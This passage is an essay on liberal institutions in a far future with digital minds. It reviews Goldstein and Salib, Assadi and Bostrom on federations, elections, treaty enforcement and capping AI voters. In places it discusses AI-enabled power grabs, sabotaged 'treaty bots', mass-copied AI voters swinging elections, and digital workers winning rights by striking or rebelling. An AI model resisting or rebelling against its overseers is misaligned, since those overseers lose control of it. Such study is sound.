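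Goldstein and Salib judge institutions by their average results. Suppose a small group with good values had a 20 percent chance of seizing power and achieving 50 percent of the best possible future. On average, it would achieve 10 percent. A liberal society certain to achieve 45 percent would be a much better choice, even though the group would achieve more if it succeeded.

### A federation that loosens as it widens

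In their example of a liberal far future, humans and AIs have settled a large part of the reachable universe. Some planets govern themselves with little outside influence. Large regions have agreed on the constitutional ground rules needed for peaceful relations. There are many levels of federation above the planets, and the levels that cover more places require less of them.

The widest level might have the same short list of rules as a liberal singleton, but it would be the weakest level instead of the strongest. If it made a moral mistake, planets could ignore it or govern themselves by better rules, but they could also ignore it when it was right.

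Control of resources raises a similar problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that whoever reaches space first will own most of it indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that first owners rarely stay dominant, because they sell to people who can use their property better, and hoarding encourages others to invent substitutes. Where markets are too slow, governments can break up a monopoly, as the United States did with Standard Oil. But that government was stronger than Standard Oil, and in a federation that is weakest at the top, there might be no higher authority strong enough to break up a company or planet that owned most of a galaxy.

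### How elections correct mistakes

Goldstein and Salib say democracy corrects errors in three ways. Voters can remove a government that is doing badly, and they can change their own institutions. Losers also accept defeat because they expect other chances to win, which keeps every policy provisional.

Such patience depends on the losers' chances of winning later elections. Suppose a party values each term in office at 10 and each term in opposition at zero, and has just lost the first of ten elections. If it has an even chance of winning each of the other nine, accepting defeat is worth 45. A coup with a 40 percent chance of winning power for all ten terms is worth 40, so the party waits. If its chance in each later election falls to 20 percent, waiting is worth 18, and a coup is worth more. (This illustration ignores the damage a coup would do.) A democracy therefore has to count votes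 honestly and also protect the losers' chance of winning later.

Goldstein and Salib think error correction will matter more in the far future. Society could develop in more directions than ever, so people will be less certain which policies to choose. Dictators may also live very long lives, which makes regular changes of government more valuable.

However, elections correct mistakes only after people have begun to suffer from them, and events could move very fast. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) consider what would happen if wars and revolutions stayed as frequent as in the past, but in the subjective time of digital minds. If digital minds lived a thousand times faster than humans and had one upheaval per subjective century, a human who lived for 80 years would experience 800 upheavals. A government elected for four calendar years would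 rule digital minds for 4,000 subjective years. Elections could be more frequent, but humans might not be able to follow the arguments. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require an extremely stable peace, more stable than ordinary politics has usually provided.

A government might also stop needing its voters. Selectorate theorists in political science argue that leaders look after the people whose support keeps them in power. A dictator can buy the loyalty of a few generals, while an elected leader has to please millions and can do so most cheaply with public goods such as roads and education. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that AGI could make autocracy more competitive, because a ruler with loyal AI soldiers and officials would not need human supporters. Rose Hadshar, whom Qureshi quotes, doubts that checks and balances that evolved at human speed will carry over to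 AI. Someone with a huge, fast AI workforce might bypass them.

### Whether liberal institutions prevent dominance

The lock-in that Finnveden and his colleagues describe needs a dominant institution, so Goldstein and Salib conclude that it is mainly a political question. In their view, elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to stop anyone from becoming dominant. They also doubt that groups in a free society would agree to a permanent bargain enforced by AI when they already have contracts and legislation, which can last as long or as briefly as people want.

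This is a good answer to the fear that someone will take over a democracy from within, but it applies less to a democracy that comes to dominate other countries. The American courts and Congress can restrain a president, but they were not designed to keep the United States from becoming more powerful than everyone else. MacAskill and Hadshar's interim world government could grow out of an AI project run by democracies.

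Faster growth in one country could be enough. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent to perhaps 95 percent. If that country outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, its share would reach only about 76 percent, but its economy would still be about three times the size of all the others combined. A large economy does not guarantee conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery make it very hard to coerce. It is uncertain whether that kind of deterrent would still work after advances in AI.

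Contracts are also a poor substitute for AI-enforced bargains between countries, because no court can force a powerful state to keep its word. Rivals that feared betrayal would have a reason to want a lasting AI system that could enforce their agreements.

### Assadi's three conditions

Even if no institution became dominant, people might still lose control of their future through the harmful evolution that Bostrom feared. Assadi calls the result an "evolutionary future". The main historical example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering. Farming societies grew larger and took land from their neighbours, who had to move, die or start farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but nobody could choose between the two ways of life for humanity.

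A similar process could lock in values even without a dominant institution. In the past, new technology has eventually changed which ways of life succeed. If technology stopped advancing, whichever ways of life were succeeding then might succeed forever. Competition could also change what people and digital minds want, so that even if they later gained control of their future, they would make different choices than they would have before.

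Assadi identifies three conditions that might prevent this. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want. Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same by agreement. Or defence could have such an advantage over attack that communities could safely ignore their competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability has a lower bound:

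P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 70, 60 and 50 percent. The lower bound is then 21 percent. If people rule out a world government, the first chance becomes 100 percent and the bound rises to 30 percent, unless they can improve the other two. (Both figures leave out the chance that humanity dies out or AI takes over first.)

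Assadi does not count competition as a danger if people set it up deliberately, such as when firms compete for customers under laws that people can change. Goldstein and Salib want this kind of competition, but someone has to be able to change the laws for all the competitors. If one country changed its laws alone, the others could outgrow it, as with Bostrom's proposed tax on single-minded rivals.

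### Whether the ground rules need an enforcer

Without a world government, Goldstein and Salib have to rely on the other two conditions. Their ground rules are a form of coordination, and their isolated planets would be safe only if defence had the advantage.

People sometimes coordinate without a ruler. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who divided their waters into numbered places in the 1970s. Each licensed fisher drew a place by lot and moved to the next one every day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries also agreed to limit the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. But while a fisher can see another boat in his place, a distant planet could spend years creating an army of digital minds before its neighbours found out.

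Agreements between states have a further problem. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed territory 60–40 instead of fighting. The first country is now stronger and can come back for more. Assadi considers two remedies:

- Each country could deposit a large sum that it would lose if it broke the treaty. A country close to world dominance might gladly pay.
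- The countries could build a "treaty bot" together, a machine that enforces the agreement. But one side might sabotage it. In a 2015 contest, programmers tried to write innocent-looking software for checking nuclear warheads that would secretly approve fakes. The winner's program could identify an object containing very little nuclear material as a real weapon.

Defence might be easier in space. Assadi compares remote planets to the islands of hunter-gatherers such as the Andamanese, whom farmers could not reach until ships improved. The distances between stars might give similar protection. The expansion of the universe will eventually separate groups of galaxies completely, but communities that wanted an uncompetitive way of life would first have to survive for tens of billions of years.

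Strong defences would also keep outsiders from stopping cruelty, as Yudkowsky feared. A commenter on *The Technology of Liberalism* imagines mass torture of simulated beings hidden by encryption so strong that outsiders could never discover it.

Goldstein and Salib are less worried than Bostrom about the opposite case, in which cheap weapons favour attack. They suggest that leaders who feared armed citizens would have more reason to share wealth and keep democratic promises. That may be true of weapons suited to a revolution, but sharing wealth does not deter someone who wants to kill everybody.

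Their ground rules therefore need an enforcer, at least against conquest and the most dangerous weapons, but it need not be a permanent world government. After Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, its navy spent decades intercepting slave ships, and its governments pressed other countries to sign treaties against the trade. Britain could do this because it had the world's strongest navy, but other powers could still resist it. A coalition of free planets might enforce a few rules in the same way.

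Like Drexler's security agreement, that coalition would nearly be a singleton if nobody could defeat it or leave it. If members could leave, it might split when an aggressor attacked. Assadi acknowledges that the boundary is unclear, and is not sure whether the United States was one state or many under the loose Articles of Confederation of the 1780s. Because a world government could become a lasting tyranny, Assadi thinks promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising.

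### Voters that anyone can copy

Democracy could also fail from within if AIs could vote. Goldstein and Salib worry that AIs could be copied in large numbers and that their makers can shape their opinions, so whoever could afford the most computing power could buy an election. If it cost $10 to create a digital voter and run it until election day, a billion dollars would buy 100 million votes.

Constitutions already protect minorities from majorities, either by adjusting the voting rules, as in the US Senate, or by putting some decisions beyond ordinary lawmaking, as the Bill of Rights does. Goldstein and Salib suggest several similar rules for AIs.

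| Rule | What it would prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No vote for AIs designed to do a particular person's bidding | One person voting many times | A maker could build AIs that sincerely share her politics |
| A limit on AIs' combined share of the vote | AIs swamping human voters | Whoever makes the most AIs could control the whole share |
| Limits on how many AIs people may make | A sudden flood of new voters | Officials would have to know what runs on private computers |
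| Random variation in the politics of new AIs | Makers producing loyal blocs | Someone has to choose the range of opinions |
| Basic liberal values installed in new AIs | Voters who would abolish elections | The founders' moral mistakes could come with the values |

Even a small share of the vote could decide elections if one person controlled it. If AIs had 10 percent of the vote and all supported the same candidate, her opponent would need more than 55.6 percent of the human vote to win.

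Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, offer another rule, under which anyone who copies herself must share her vote with the copies. If she made 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote, so copying would bring no extra power. But the copies could grow into very different people over the years, and each would still have almost no say. The rule also works poorly when a company designs new minds, since they are not copies of any voter.

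Limiting the creation of minds requires the most intrusive enforcement. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one person, one vote or regulate their production. They think society would also need to monitor private computers, partly because someone could secretly imprison or torture digital minds inside them. A digital mind could carry out the inspection, report any crime, and then discard its other memories of the visit. This would protect privacy better than Bostrom's freedom tag, but someone would have to decide what counted as a crime.

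A federation would face the problem again at every level. Fixing each member's share of the votes, as MacAskill and Hadshar propose, would stop a planet from taking over by copying its voters. The other planets could also expel such a planet or inspect its computers. Inspection would make the federation more intrusive, and an expelled planet might keep growing until it was stronger than the rest.

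### Entrenched limits

Goldstein and Salib conclude that many of these rules would probably have to go into constitutions, where an ordinary majority could not change them. Otherwise, a party that won one election could lift the limit on copying and make enough supporters to win every later election. They argue that all sides should prefer rules against copying voters if copying is expensive, nobody knows who would win the contest to copy voters, and that contest could destroy democracy for everyone.

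The argument is persuasive, but it weakens the case for error correction, because the rules about who counts as a voter would be among the hardest to change.

Those rules could also become much less fair over time. Suppose founders limit AIs to 10 percent of the vote when AIs are few and people doubt that they have feelings. Later there are 8 billion humans and 72 billion digital minds that people recognise as persons. Each human vote would count for 81 times as much as a digital one, and humans, who benefit from the rule, would hold 90 percent of the votes on whether to change it.

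Shulman and Bostrom offer a test that could help founders avoid the worst mistakes. They ask whether people would accept the same restriction on humans with the same abilities. If humans could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit births, so limits on copying minds need not be discriminatory. A cap on the votes of all digital minds would be harder to defend, because it would also take votes from a digital mind that had never copied itself.

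Goldstein and Salib leave the choice between these rules open, partly because it depends on whether AIs have welfare that matters morally, a question the founders in the test case got wrong.

### Moral progress and the digital workers

Liberal societies may find such errors through public debate. Goldstein and Salib consider MacAskill's worry that people will avoid moral arguments that might change their minds. They reply that avoiding argument makes it harder to spread one's beliefs. A visionary can protect his beliefs by retreating to the desert, but they may die with him. If he preaches to others, he risks hearing a good objection. Societies should improve if open exchange favours truth over ideas that are merely catchy. It is uncertain whether it does, and a powerful group might be able to spread its views without listening to anybody.

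Goldstein and Salib do not think their case depends on moral progress. Markets can make people better off even when everyone in them is selfish, so a society with fixed and mistaken values might still be the best anyone can achieve. This argument applies most directly if welfare consists in satisfying preferences, and they acknowledge that lock-in is more worrying if welfare depends on other things, such as pleasure or friendship. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt instead argues for long-term liberalism from freedom and moral uncertainty. On that view, people's ability to revise their values could matter much more.

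A defense of liberalism that does not rely on moral progress must accept that a grave value error might last. This could happen in the test case, where digital workers count as equipment and own nothing. Market prices therefore reflect what they want only where it affects their output. A worker cannot sign a contract or keep her wages, so she cannot buy her freedom even if it is worth more to her than to her owner. This prevents the trades that, in theory, should lead people with low bargaining costs to an efficient result.

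Elections might make her position worse. To protect humans whose jobs disappear, Goldstein and Salib would tax the owners of AI and share the money widely. This would work well for humans, but it would also give every voter an income from digital labour, so abolition would threaten the incomes of the whole electorate as well as those of the owners.

They also offer a way to correct the error before everyone agrees that it is one. They want AIs with their own goals to have legal rights and duties, because an AI with something to lose has a reason to obey the law. They also suggest that poor AI agents who could resist their rulers might want a share of the wealth. In the history they draw on, elites extended the vote partly because they feared revolution and nobody trusted a promise to raise taxes on the rich. Digital workers who could strike or rebel might gain rights in the same way, but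 those built to enjoy obeying would not have that leverage.

Without a world charter, one country could begin abolition by granting citizenship to digital minds and sheltering those who escaped from elsewhere. No central power could order it to send them back, and its example might persuade other countries, as in Nozick's framework. But it would have to pay its digital citizens or let them choose other work, while its rivals kept their digital minds working without pay. If unpaid labour made those rivals grow faster, competition could spread this injustice, much as it once spread farming. Free countries could refuse to trade with them, but any country that broke the boycott would profit.
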